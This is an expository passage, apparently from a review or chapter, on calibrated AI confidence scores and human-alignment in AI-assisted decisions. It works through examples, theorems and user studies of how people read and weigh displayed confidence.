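The right-hand column shows that the AI is perfectly calibrated. The bottom row shows that the traveller's leaning is informative, since flights are late 55% of the time when the traveller leans yes and 45% when the traveller leans no. The best policy picks the more likely outcome in each cell and is right (95 + 75 + 85 + 65)/4 = 80% of the time.

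That policy isn't monotone. It says "late" when only one of the two signs points that way, and "on time" when both do. Only six monotone policies exist for a table of this size:

| Monotone policy | Right |
|---|---|
| Always say on time | 50% |
| Always say late | 50% |
| Say late only if the AI displays 60% and the gate is crowded | 42.5% |
| Follow the gate | 55% |
| Follow the AI | 60% |
| Say late unless the AI displays 40% and the gate is quiet | 72.5% |

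The best of them is right 7.5 percentage points less often than the 80% policy. The whole difference comes from stormy days with a crowded gate, where it is right 35% of the time instead of 65%. Choosing among the six at random doesn't help, because that only averages their results. Recalibrating the AI doesn't help either, since its scores are already calibrated. Each score covers two groups of cases with very different chances. This is the grouping loss that Perez-Lebel and colleagues measured, except that here the user can see which group a case belongs to.

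A traveller who understood why gates fill up could easily reach 80%. It's therefore a little odd to call the monotone policies the rational ones, since someone who knew all four chances wouldn't follow one. But a user can't tell from a displayed percentage which facts went into it. A user who doesn't know whether the AI has considered the storm has little choice except to give each of the two confidences a weight and combine them, and any such weighing is monotone.

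### Human-alignment

The trouble in the example is that more confidence on both sides can go with a lower chance of the outcome. A score is human-aligned if this never happens, that is, if the true chance of the outcome never falls when the AI's confidence and the user's own confidence both rise or stay the same. The maximum alignment error measures the worst violation:

$$\text{MAE} = \max_{a \le a',\; h \le h'} \bigl[P(y = 1 \mid a, h) - P(y = 1 \mid a', h')\bigr].$$

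For the flights, the error is 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50, because on stormy days the chance drops by that much when the traveller's confidence goes up. A perfectly aligned score has an error of 0.

The definition uses only the order of the AI's scores, so the alignment error would still be 0.50 if the display showed 70% and 99% instead of 40% and 60%. An aligned score stays aligned under any distortion that preserves this order, however high its ECE becomes. A score can therefore be calibrated or human-aligned without being both.

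Theorem 5 in the 2023 paper says that some monotone policy comes close to the best policy when the alignment error is small. The shortfall is at most proportional to the error, with a constant that depends on the payoffs. If the payoff is simply 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, a short argument gives a bound. Write $\alpha$ for the alignment error and $p(a, h)$ for the true chance of yes. Let $m(a, h)$ be the highest true chance among all pairs in which neither confidence exceeds $a$ and $h$. This $m$ can't fall as the confidences rise, so the rule "say yes when $m - \alpha/2$ is above one half" is monotone. By the definition of the error, $m$ lies between $p$ and $p + \alpha$, so $m - \alpha/2$ is within $\alpha/2$ of the truth. The rule can only choose wrongly where $p$ is within $\alpha/2$ of one half, and a wrong choice there costs $|2p - 1|$, which is at most $\alpha$. Hence

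$$\text{accuracy of the best policy} - \text{accuracy of the best monotone policy} \le \alpha.$$

With an alignment error of 0.02, the best monotone policy loses at most two percentage points, and with an error of 0 it loses nothing. For the flights, the bound is 50 points but the actual loss is 7.5, so a large alignment error means the loss could be large but doesn't estimate its size.

One way to obtain alignment is multicalibration with the user's own confidence defining the groups. The score must then be calibrated separately among the cases where the user is doubtful, the cases where the user is fairly sure, and so on:

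$$P(y = 1 \mid a, h) = a \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } h.$$

Alignment follows because, if $a \le a'$, the true chance at $(a, h)$ is $a$, which is no higher than $a'$, the true chance at $(a', h')$. If each displayed number is off by at most $\varepsilon$ within its group, the alignment error is at most $2\varepsilon$.

Multicalibration of this kind also restores the guarantee from the start of the section. The displayed number already takes the user's confidence into account, so the user can again take it at face value. In the airport example, the system would first ask the traveller for a leaning. Depending on the weather, it would then display 5% or 85% to a traveller at a quiet gate, and 75% or 35% to a traveller at a crowded one. Anyone who believed those numbers would be right 80% of the time.

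For travellers at a crowded gate, this repair changes the old 40% to 75% and the old 60% to 35%, which reverses their order. Histogram binning can do this because it replaces each score with the observed rate in its bin, but temperature scaling can't because it keeps scores in the same order. The repair also needs records of what users thought before they saw the AI's score, matched with outcomes, and few developers collect those.

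Like calibration, alignment is of little use without resolution. Suppose the system displayed 45% to every traveller at a quiet gate and 55% to every traveller at a crowded one, whatever the weather. This display is multicalibrated on the user's leaning and perfectly aligned, but it shows travellers only their own track record. The best they can do with it is 55%, well below the 72.5% available from the misaligned original.

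### Having a good policy and finding it

Theorem 5 shows that a good monotone policy exists, but not that anyone will use it. All six rules for the flights are monotone, and they range from 42.5% to 72.5%.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that alignment at least makes the best policy easier to discover. The argument has some merit, since four levels of user confidence and twelve levels of AI confidence allow $2^{48}$ (about 281 trillion) policies, but only 1,820 monotone ones. For each level of their own confidence, users need to find only the AI confidence level at which their decision should change, and that level should be lower when they are more confident.

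The best joint policy can still be hard to find. Suppose the AI and the user each hold a confidence of either 40% or 70%, and the four combinations are equally common. The outcome always happens when both are at 70% and happens 40% of the time otherwise. Each party is perfectly calibrated, because the outcome happens (100 + 40)/2 = 70% of the time when that party is at 70%, and 40% of the time when it is at 40%. The score is also perfectly aligned. Alone, each party is right 65% of the time. The best joint policy says yes only when both are at 70%, and it is right 70% of the time.

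Many people would instead average the two numbers when they disagree. The average of 40 and 70 is 55, so they would say yes. Others would go with whichever party is more certain, and they would also say yes, because 70 is further from 50 than 40 is. But the outcome happens only 40% of the time in those cases. Both groups are right 60% of the time overall, less often than if the AI or the user had decided alone.

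In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that combine the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes-or-no answer. They prove that any such rule is less accurate than the least accurate party in some situation, unless it essentially always defers to the same party. This applies to averaging, majority votes and deferring to the most confident party.

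This happens because a confidence score can be calibrated on its own and badly off once another party's score is known. In the example, the AI's 70% is correct on average, but the true probability is 100% when the user is also at 70% and 40% when the user isn't. Even a calibrated 95% can be wrong most of the time in the cases where the other party disagrees. Only an exact 0% or 100% avoids this problem, because an event that always happens in a set of cases also always happens in every part of that set. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest a cautious division of labour, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct errors it is certain about.

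The theorem is a worst-case result. A rule that fails in a constructed case may work well in a given clinic, and we can't tell from the theorem how likely that is. Peng and colleagues surveyed methods that combine predictions successfully and found that each relies on either some independence between the parties or data about how the parties' predictions and the outcomes are related. Jury theorems and random forests use independence, while boosting and the algorithms that learn which expert to follow use data. A person who reads a percentage next to an answer usually has neither the independence nor the data.

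### A card game with adjustable alignment

The 2023 paper reports tests on four tasks in which a classifier had advised people, and concludes only that alignment may lead to better decisions. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tests this more directly, with a card game in which the researchers could change the alignment while the AI stayed calibrated. They recruited 703 people online.

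In each of 24 rounds, a participant looked at 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The program then picked one card at random from the whole pile. The participant guessed its colour and said how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence that it was red and could revise both answers. A right final guess earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, and each point was worth £0.12 at the end. Participants saw the picked card after every round.

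The AI's confidence took twelve values, from 1/13 to 12/13. Each value was paired with two kinds of pile, one with a share of red cards somewhat above the AI's confidence and one with a share below it by the same amount. Each participant saw each kind once. This made the AI perfectly calibrated by design. When it displayed 69%, for example, the card was red in 69% of cases on average.

To vary the alignment, the researchers changed which cards the participants saw. One group saw an unbiased sample. In a second group (the "away" group), the sampling exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's number. If the pile was redder than the number indicated, the program favoured red cards four to one. In a third (the "toward" group), the program favoured black cards in the same situation, which hid the difference by pulling the visible cards towards the AI's number. Among rounds with the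 same AI number, participants in the toward group tended to be less confident of red when red was more likely.

A fourth group had the same kind of cards as the toward group but a realigned AI. The researchers realigned it using multicalibration by histogram binning. They collected data from 302 further participants, divided the participants' stated confidence into four bands, sorted the AI's scores within each band into five bins, and replaced each score with the average share of red cards in its bin. The other four groups of numbers below come from about 100 people each.

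| Group | Maximum alignment error | Expected alignment error | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.055 |
| Away | 0.10 | 0.00065 | 0.090 |
| Toward | 0.20 | 0.00693 | 0.036 |
| Toward, realigned AI | 0.12 | 0.00236 | 0.033 |

The expected alignment error averages the violations over all ordered pairs of confidence levels instead of taking the worst one. It was more than 20 times as high in the toward group as in the unbiased group. The ECE was designed to be 0 but came out slightly higher in practice. Among the three groups with the original AI, the worst-aligned group had the lowest ECE, so an engineer who compared them by ECE would have picked the wrong one.

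Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez scored each guess by whether it matched the majority colour of the whole pile, which removes the luck of the draw. They separated the rounds in which a participant's first guess was already the best one from those in which it wasn't. After a poor first guess, participants in the unbiased and away groups ended up with the best guess more often than those in the toward group, by at least 0.15. The evidence for both differences was strong, with ratios above 100 to 1. Better alignment also had a drawback, because in some rounds the AI misled participants in the unbiased and away groups whose first guess had been right.

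Realigning the AI had a much smaller effect. It raised the rate of best final guesses by 0.02 after both good and poor first guesses. The evidence for this increase was strong after good first guesses but weak, at 2.59 to 1, after poor ones. The researchers expect a larger gain from finer bins or more calibration data, since their procedure removed only part of the alignment error.

The 0.15 difference came from comparing the three groups with the original AI, which saw the same AI display but had different knowledge. An engineer can't choose which cards users have seen. The small gain of 0.02 in the realigned group is a better guide to what a developer could achieve, because that is the only group in which the researchers changed the AI's numbers and left the users' evidence alone.

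The sampling also affected how helpful the AI could be after a poor first guess. In the away group, the sampling could make a mostly red pile look black only if the AI's number was higher than the true share of red, so the number was above 50% and pointed to the right colour. In the toward group, this could happen only if the AI's number was lower than the true share, and sometimes it was below 50%. When it was, both the AI's number and the cards pointed to the wrong colour, and the participant had no reason to reconsider. The toward group therefore had worse advice in the rounds that produced the headline result, and didn't merely make worse use of equally good advice, though one could reply that this is precisely how misalignment does harm. The explanation fits the unbiased group less well, and that group also showed a gain of at least 0.15.

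The result also doesn't test the theorem very directly. The researchers calculated that the best monotone policy would have done almost equally well in each group, but the participants' actual results differed noticeably more. Theorem 5 limits how much the best monotone policy can lose, so it can't explain a gap between groups in which that policy would have performed about the same. Any effect alignment had in the game came mostly from changing how close people came to the best monotone policy's performance. The participants did match one of the theory's assumptions, since on average they were more likely to guess red when either their own confidence or the AI's was higher.

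The game was also unusually favorable to the users. They had seen 21 cards, while the AI's number was about as informative as seeing 13, and they needed no knowledge beyond basic probability. The researchers also excluded between 9 and 20 participants per group whose answers on simple check rounds were far from everyone else's. But participants had only 24 rounds to learn when to give the AI's number more weight than their own impression. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez think people in the better-aligned groups would have learned this with more play, but they didn't test it.

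### Evidence counted twice

In the airport and card game examples, users have evidence that the AI lacks. They often also have some of the same evidence as the AI, which creates a different problem.

Suppose a patient has an even chance of an infection before any tests. A blood test comes back positive, and positive results are four times as common among infected patients as among others. The odds of infection are now four to one, so an AI that has only the test result displays 80%. The doctor has the same result but has also examined the patient and found a sign that is six times as common in patients without the infection. If the test and the sign are otherwise unrelated, the doctor's odds are 4 × 1/6 = 2/3, a chance of 40%.

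The AI's 80% and the doctor's 40% are both calibrated, but 40% is the right answer given everything that anyone knows, because the doctor already has all the AI's evidence. A doctor who treats the AI's 80% as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by four again, which counts the blood test twice and gives odds of 8/3, or 73%. The doctor then switches from "no infection" to "infection" and is right in 40% of such cases instead of 60%. Averaging 40% and 80% gives 60%, which leads to the same mistaken switch.

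Human-alignment doesn't prevent this problem. The true chance always equals the doctor's own confidence, whatever the AI displays, so the score is perfectly aligned even though the best policy is to ignore it. Multicalibration on the doctor's confidence removes the problem, because a system that took the doctor's 40% confidence into account would display 40%.

Always ignoring an AI that agrees would be a mistake too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two flags based on independent evidence raise it to 83.1%. If the AI has merely reread the doctor's X-ray and always reaches the same verdict, the chance stays at 6.5%. The flags and both parties' calibration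 records look the same in either case.

Economists call the habit of treating overlapping evidence as independent "correlation neglect". Amin and colleagues cite laboratory experiments on the habit, along with radiologists' handling of AI predictions, as evidence that it is common. They then work out when it makes assistance harmful. In their model, the person and the AI each estimate a quantity by averaging a number of small clues. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Write $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ for the amount of information in the starting estimate, the person's clues and the AI's clues, each measured as one divided by a variance. If $S$ is the sum of the three, a person who neglects the overlap has an average squared error of

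$$\frac{1}{S}\left(1 + 2\lambda\,\frac{\tau_A}{S}\right).$$

The error would be $1/S$ if the clues really were separate, and the overlap accounts for the rest. Without the AI, the error is $1/(\tau_0 + \tau_H)$. Comparing the errors with and without the AI shows that the AI always helps when less than half of its clues are familiar. When more than half are familiar, it does harm unless $\tau_A$ exceeds $(\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1)$.

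When $\tau_0 = \tau_H = 1$, the AI is weaker ($\tau_A = 0.5$), and the overlap is 80%, the person's error alone is 0.5. Combining the two estimates correctly would lower it to 0.493, but neglecting the overlap raises it to 0.528. A stronger AI would do less harm, but at this overlap the assisted person never beats both the person alone and the AI alone, however strong the AI is. In the model, people know exactly how informative each source is and err only about the overlap, so they have calibrated trust in each source but can still do worse by consulting the AI.

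Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, apply the same idea to yes-or-no decisions and let people give the AI's evidence only a fraction $\beta$ of its proper weight. For people who neglect overlap, a weak AI does harm only when the overlap exceeds $1 - \beta/2$, which is 50% at full weight and 75% at half weight. Too little trust partly cancels the double counting, so teaching these people to give the AI its full weight could lower their accuracy.

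Kong and colleagues looked for both errors in ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants recorded an answer and their confidence in it, saw the response of one of two language models from 2024, and answered again. In the 2,199 usable pairs of answers, assistance raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%.

Double counting was a minor problem. The estimated overlap was 7% for the larger model, GPT-4o, and 13% for the smaller, Llama-3.1-8b. By subject, it was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. These are all far below the level at which the theoretical model predicts harm, and the data also ruled out the hypothesis that people ignore overlap altogether. The larger error was giving the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved. People assisted by GPT-4o were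 right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone.

These figures come from one set of exam-style questions, and a doctor and an AI that read the same scan may share far more than 7% of their evidence. The low weight participants gave the AI's evidence may also partly reflect missing information rather than distrust. Kong and colleagues measured that evidence by how often the AI answered each question correctly over as many as 50 attempts, but participants saw only one response. When the researchers simulated a rule that weighed the participant's stated confidence against the AI's record on each question, it did 2.6 percentage points better than the people assisted by GPT-4o but 1.4 points worse than those assisted by the smaller model. Kong and colleagues attribute the worse result to the participants' ability to read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule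 could not do.

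## How people read a displayed confidence

People in the ChatBench data had to judge how far to trust a language model's answer from the answer itself. A displayed confidence should make that judgment easier, but before it can change a decision, the user has to notice the number, work out which event it refers to, and use it to judge how likely the answer is to be correct. The user then compares that likelihood with their own chance of being right and chooses an answer. Users can misuse even a perfectly calibrated number at any of these steps.

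### Noticing the number and knowing what it refers to

Experiments make it easy to notice a displayed confidence. Nizri and colleagues showed participants a chance of rain or of loan repayment, and had them recall the prediction and the outcome after each case. Other studies, such as *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), exclude people who fail attention checks. People at work get no such prompting, so these experiments probably overstate how often users take in a displayed confidence.

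A user who notices the number may still connect it with the wrong event. In the loan task, a displayed 20% meant a 20% chance that the borrower would repay, which was strong advice to refuse the loan. Someone who took it as the chance that the system was right would have ignored that advice. Rain forecasts cause similar confusion.

The scale can be ambiguous. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), an AI named the more common of two colours of dots and displayed a confidence from 0% to 100%. An AI that chooses between two options should never be less than 50% confident in its choice, because it could always switch to the other one. A participant who saw 30% might reasonably have read it as weak evidence for the chosen colour instead of a 70% chance that the AI was wrong.

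Studies also differ in how they describe the confidence score to participants. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, told participants that the prediction was "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, presented the score as the model's own belief about its chance of being correct. The first wording sounds like a track record and the second like an opinion. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that their participants may have regarded accuracy figures as facts and confidence scores as estimates.

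### Two curves for distorted reading

Even when users know what a number refers to, they may read it as higher or lower than it is. Researchers commonly describe this distortion with one of two curves.

The probability weighting function comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. If the displayed probability is $p$, its weight is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

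When $\gamma = 1$, the weight equals the displayed number. Smaller values of $\gamma$ flatten the middle of the curve, so people overweight low probabilities and underweight high ones. Nizri and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.71$, at which 90% counts as about 79%, 10% counts as about 17%, and the switch from overweighting to underweighting occurs at about 39%.

Users can therefore weigh the same confidence differently depending on how the system states it. A user who sees "90% likely to be right" weights being right at 79%, while a user who sees "10% likely to be wrong" weights being wrong at 17%, which leaves 83% for being right.

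This curve is only indirect evidence about how people read AI systems. Economists fit it to choices between gambles, so it measures how much weight people give a probability when they decide, which may differ from how likely they believe the outcome is. Nizri and colleagues use the curve to choose which number to display. They took the value of 0.71 from earlier work on people in the United States and did not measure it for their own participants.

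The other curve is linear in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 90% is odds of nine to one. With $c$ for the displayed confidence and $v$ for perceived correctness, the curve is

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + s\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The intercept $b$ represents the user's general opinion of the AI. It raises or lowers the odds by the same factor, $e^b$, at every displayed number. The slope $s$ measures how strongly the user responds to differences between numbers. A user with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 takes every number at face value. A user with a slope between 0 and 1 responds too little to differences, one with a slope of 0 ignores the number, and one with a negative slope trusts the AI less when it displays more confidence.

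Li and Steyvers estimated this curve for 200 people recruited online. In each of 50 rounds, a participant watched moving dots for one second, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The dots came in two colours, always in equal numbers, so the displayed confidence was the only useful guide. Li and Steyvers inferred an average intercept of 0.60 and slope of 0.69 at the start, but the curve changed with practice.

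At those values, a user reads a displayed 90% as about 89%. The slope reduces the odds from 9 to $9^{0.69} \approx 4.55$, and the intercept multiplies them by $e^{0.60} \approx 1.82$, giving odds of about 8.3 to 1. The user reads a displayed 50% as about 65%, because the slope does not change odds of 1 and the intercept raises them to 1.82.

| Displayed | Weight under $w(p)$, $\gamma = 0.71$ | Log-odds curve, $b = 0.60$, $s = 0.69$ |
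|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 29% |
| 30% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 46% | 65% |
| 70% | 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 79% | 89% |
| 99% | 95% | 98% |

The weighting function and the log-odds curve are both too flat, but they predict different mistakes. Suppose an AI correctly displays 90% confidence on the strong half of its answers and 50% on the weak half. An expert who is right 85% of the time should follow the AI on the strong half. Under the weighting function, the expert reads 90% as 79%, keeps their own answers and loses five percentage points of accuracy on that half. Under the log-odds curve, the expert chooses correctly, but a novice who is right 60% of the time reads 50% as 65%, follows the AI on the weak half and loses ten points there.

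These examples assume that users judge their own accuracy correctly and distort only the AI's. If they distorted both in the same way, they would still choose correctly, because a rising curve preserves the order of any two numbers.

The starting values are also less certain than they look. Participants answered only "correct" or "wrong", so a statistical model was needed to infer their beliefs. The starting slopes had an average of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.8. If slopes are normally distributed, as in the model, about a third of people would start out trusting the AI less when it was more confident. That seems unlikely, and a single average curve probably describes few individuals well.

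### From belief to behaviour

Zhang and colleagues tested whether displayed confidence changes what people do. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants did 40 more. For each case, they made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, and the researchers had checked that it was well calibrated. The cases came in equal numbers from each ten-point band of AI confidence between 50% and 100%.

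Participants who saw the AI's confidence score chose the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see the score chose it about equally often in every confidence band. The effect of showing the score differed between bands (F(4, 256) = 15.8, p < 0.001). The pattern held even among participants who had to decide whether to delegate a case without seeing the AI's prediction.

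Yet displaying confidence did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the cases that were hard for the AI and those that were hard for people. The AI was right on 75% of cases and the participants on 65%, and the AI was more accurate in every confidence band. When its confidence was high, participants usually agreed with it already, so their greater readiness to switch to its answer changed few final answers. When its confidence was low, the participants' own answers were no more accurate than the AI's.

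In this experiment, the score never fell low enough that a typical participant should have stopped following the AI. The best simple policy was always to choose the AI, which needs no score. Zhang and colleagues count the participants' behaviour as better calibrated trust because it varied with the AI's confidence, but someone who is right less than 60% of the time on such cases makes a mistake by keeping their own answer when the score is 60%. The experiment shows that people respond to differences in confidence, but it couldn't show much benefit from the response because the participants could add little accuracy where the AI was weak. Only nine people took part in each of its eight conditions, so it could also have missed a small gain.

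On a similar task, Ma and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between 50 people who saw the AI's calibrated confidence and 44 who did not. Those who saw it followed less of the AI's bad advice but also less of its good advice.

Rechkemmer and Yin compared a model's confidence with two other signs of its quality, the accuracy that researchers claim for it and the accuracy that users observe. Their 1,224 participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Some saw only confidence scores between 50% and 80%, and others only scores between 80% and 100%. Independently of the confidence range, the researchers told participants that the model had been right on either 60% or 90% of earlier cases. After 20 predictions, participants learned that it had been right on either 55% or 95% of them. They then made 20 more predictions, on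 which every version of the model gave the same answers and was right 16 times.

The table gives the effects in the second round as differences between group averages, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$).

| Higher value of | Belief that each prediction is right | Switching to the AI's answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed confidence | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
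| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Confidence had the largest effect on perceived correctness and no clear effect on behaviour. Rechkemmer and Yin's supplementary results show a similar pattern in the first round. Among participants whose AI got 55% right in that round, confidence accounted for about 11% of the variation in belief but only 0.5% of the variation in switching.

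One explanation they offer is that people switch only when their belief passes a threshold. In that same group, participants who saw high scores thought the predictions 7.2 percentage points more likely to be right than those who saw low scores, although the midpoints of the two ranges were 25 points apart. A shift of seven points will often leave a person on the same side of the threshold. The effect on belief may be partly an artefact, because the researchers asked participants for a probability between 0 and 1 just after showing them one, and some may have used the displayed number as a starting point.

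This result conflicts less directly with Zhang and colleagues' finding than it seems to, because the two experiments showed people different ranges of scores. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, each person saw scores from 50% to 100% and could treat a 90% answer differently from a 60% answer. In the speed-dating experiment, each person saw only high scores or only low ones. It therefore tested whether people trust a generally confident model more, and was less able to show whether they use confidence to tell one model's good answers from its bad ones. Rechkemmer and Yin add that a score may matter more when it is the only sign of quality people see.

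Participants' heavy reliance on observed accuracy wasn't very sensible. Eleven right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 34% to 74%. In the second round, the AI was right 80% of the time, while participants on their own were right only 63% of the time, so those who followed the AI less often after seeing a poor first round usually became less accurate as a result.

### Numbers, labels and explanations

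Designers can replace a percentage with a label, a frequency, a range or a suggestion. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), which collects advice on this choice, recommends numbers where people expect statistics. In other situations it recommends translating confidence into familiar concepts or suggested actions, because a number alone may not help people understand a result. It also advises designers to generally hide results when confidence is low, provided that confidence corresponds to the quality of the results.

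Each alternative makes one step easier and can make another harder. A frequency such as "8 times out of 10" prompts the user to think of a group of similar cases, but the user has to guess what makes them similar. A label such as "high confidence" is quick to read, but the user has to guess what number it represents. A range such as 60–80% shows that the estimate is uncertain, but someone choosing between two answers still needs a single number to compare with their own accuracy. A suggestion such as "check this answer" removes the need for that comparison by using the designer's threshold, which may be wrong for an expert or a novice.

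He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's accuracy, but that this understanding did not necessarily improve their reliance on the system or their results.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with explanations on two kinds of problem. In one experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel of a pattern. One group worked alone, and the other four saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap of the image, or the AI's probability for every option. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

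People working alone got 24.6% right, while the four assisted groups got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group shown probabilities did best, but the differences between assisted groups weren't statistically significant. The probability group also rated its display as clearer than the explanation groups rated theirs. When the AI was wrong, people shown probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for people shown written explanations. That difference is suggestive at most, because the comparison of all four groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055) and these two groups saw answers from different AI models.

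Participants did not use all the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues tried a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was far enough above the second-highest, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. On the same responses, the rule was right 69.5% of the time, nine percentage points more than the participants. Cohen and colleagues devised the rule after the experiment, so it might do less well on new data.

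In another experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was again right on 60% of them. People who saw probabilities got only 47.0% right, about the same as the 48.5% scored by people who saw only the AI's answer. Both groups would have done better by copying every answer. People who read the AI's explanations got 72.5% right, more than the AI itself. Unlike a probability, an explanation contains reasoning that readers can check for mistakes.

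The experiment is a better test of format than of calibration, because choosing questions to produce a fixed error rate can distort the link between a model's probabilities and its accuracy. If a model is usually right on LSAT questions, its probabilities will be too high on a set chosen to include four errors in ten.

### Comparing the AI with oneself

A user who reads a displayed 80% correctly still has to decide whether 80% is better than their own chance of being right. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.75). For example, a person who switched half the time at a confidence of 3 would switch about 37% of the time at 4 and 25% at 5.

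Resisting advice when one is sure is reasonable only if being sure is a good sign of being right. These participants' confidence averaged 3.66 out of 5, but they got only 37.0% of the puzzles right before they saw the AI's answer. The interface showed that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet their accuracy rose to only 49.8% after they saw its answers. The study was small and the analysis exploratory. Participants also didn't see a separate confidence score for each puzzle, so the result shows how self-confidence affects the response to an AI's answer, but not how people weigh self-confidence against a displayed score.

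People's self-confidence also affects their opinion of the AI. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports that when people had no information about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them when they were confident. An overconfident user who judges an AI this way will think less of it when it correctly disagrees with them. *Why not both?* (2023) warns that self-confidence can also distort studies that measure trust by agreement and switching.

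In Ma and colleagues' study with 94 participants, people with poor self-calibration were more likely to give a wrong final answer, both when the AI's advice was right (rank correlation 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Part of this link may be automatic, because a person who starts with many confident mistakes has a high self-calibration error and will also have more wrong final answers unless the AI corrects those mistakes.

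The researchers then tested three ways to improve self-calibration among 241 people working without an AI. Thinking of reasons why an answer might be wrong helped, and so did feedback comparing people's earlier confidence with their accuracy. Betting coins on each answer had no clear effect. People in the untreated group had the worst self-calibration, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the two improved groups did.

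In a final study, 57 people received the feedback and 60 didn't, and then all worked with an AI that displayed its confidence. When a person and the AI disagreed, people who had received feedback more often followed whichever was more confident. They missed less of the AI's good advice, but accepted its bad advice about as often as the others did. Their final answers were more accurate than the other group's and more accurate than the AI's, which were 75% correct.

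Better self-calibration may explain only part of that gain. Participants who received the feedback also answered 20 extra practice questions, and they were already right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's advice. When Ma and colleagues looked only at cases in which a participant initially disagreed with the AI, they found no significant difference in final accuracy.

Following the more confident party also raised errors when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. Calibration can't eliminate such cases. In the first study, the AI's confidence averaged 60% on ten questions, of which it got six right, and 90% on ten others, of which it got nine right. It was well calibrated, but it was unsure and right on six questions and confident and wrong on one. More generally, Peng and colleagues' theorem shows that deferring to the more confident party is one of the rules that can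 do worse than either party alone.

### Drift towards the AI's confidence

Users compare the AI's displayed confidence with their confidence in themselves, but the display can also change their self-confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict incomes in three stages of 40 questions each. Participants worked alone in the first and third stages and with an AI in the second. The AI was right on 80% of the second-stage questions and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated overall.

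On every question, participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's. Even so, their average confidence moved closer to 80.4% in the second stage, narrowing the gap by 0.42 standard deviations compared with the first stage. In the third stage, without the AI, the gap widened slightly but was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than in the first. The shift was similar whether the AI advised the participant, shared the decision as an equal or made the decision itself.

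Immediate feedback on which answers were right weakened the effect. Without feedback, the gap shrank by 0.53 standard deviations while people worked with the AI and was still 0.41 smaller afterwards. With feedback, it shrank by 0.32, and in the third stage it no longer differed significantly from its initial size.

Every group saw the AI's confidence in the second stage, so the experiment doesn't show how much people's confidence would have changed through practice alone. Li and colleagues found no change in participants' accuracy between stages, which makes it less likely that they had simply learned the task. In the third stage, participants' confidence moved partway back, which also suggests that the AI caused at least some of the change.

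In another experiment, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions on cases where the AI's certainty was high than on cases where it was low (F(1, 207) = 27.9, p < 0.001). The difference was only 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and it may partly be because easier questions tend to make both people and AI systems more certain.

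When a person's confidence drifts toward the AI's, their self-calibration can get worse even if the AI is perfectly calibrated, because the AI's confidence reflects its own accuracy rather than the person's. Participants in Li and colleagues' experiment were right only about 64% of the time on their own. If someone with that accuracy goes from 70% to 80% confidence, their overconfidence grows from about six percentage points to 16. Someone who drifts down from 95% to 80% becomes better calibrated, although still overconfident.

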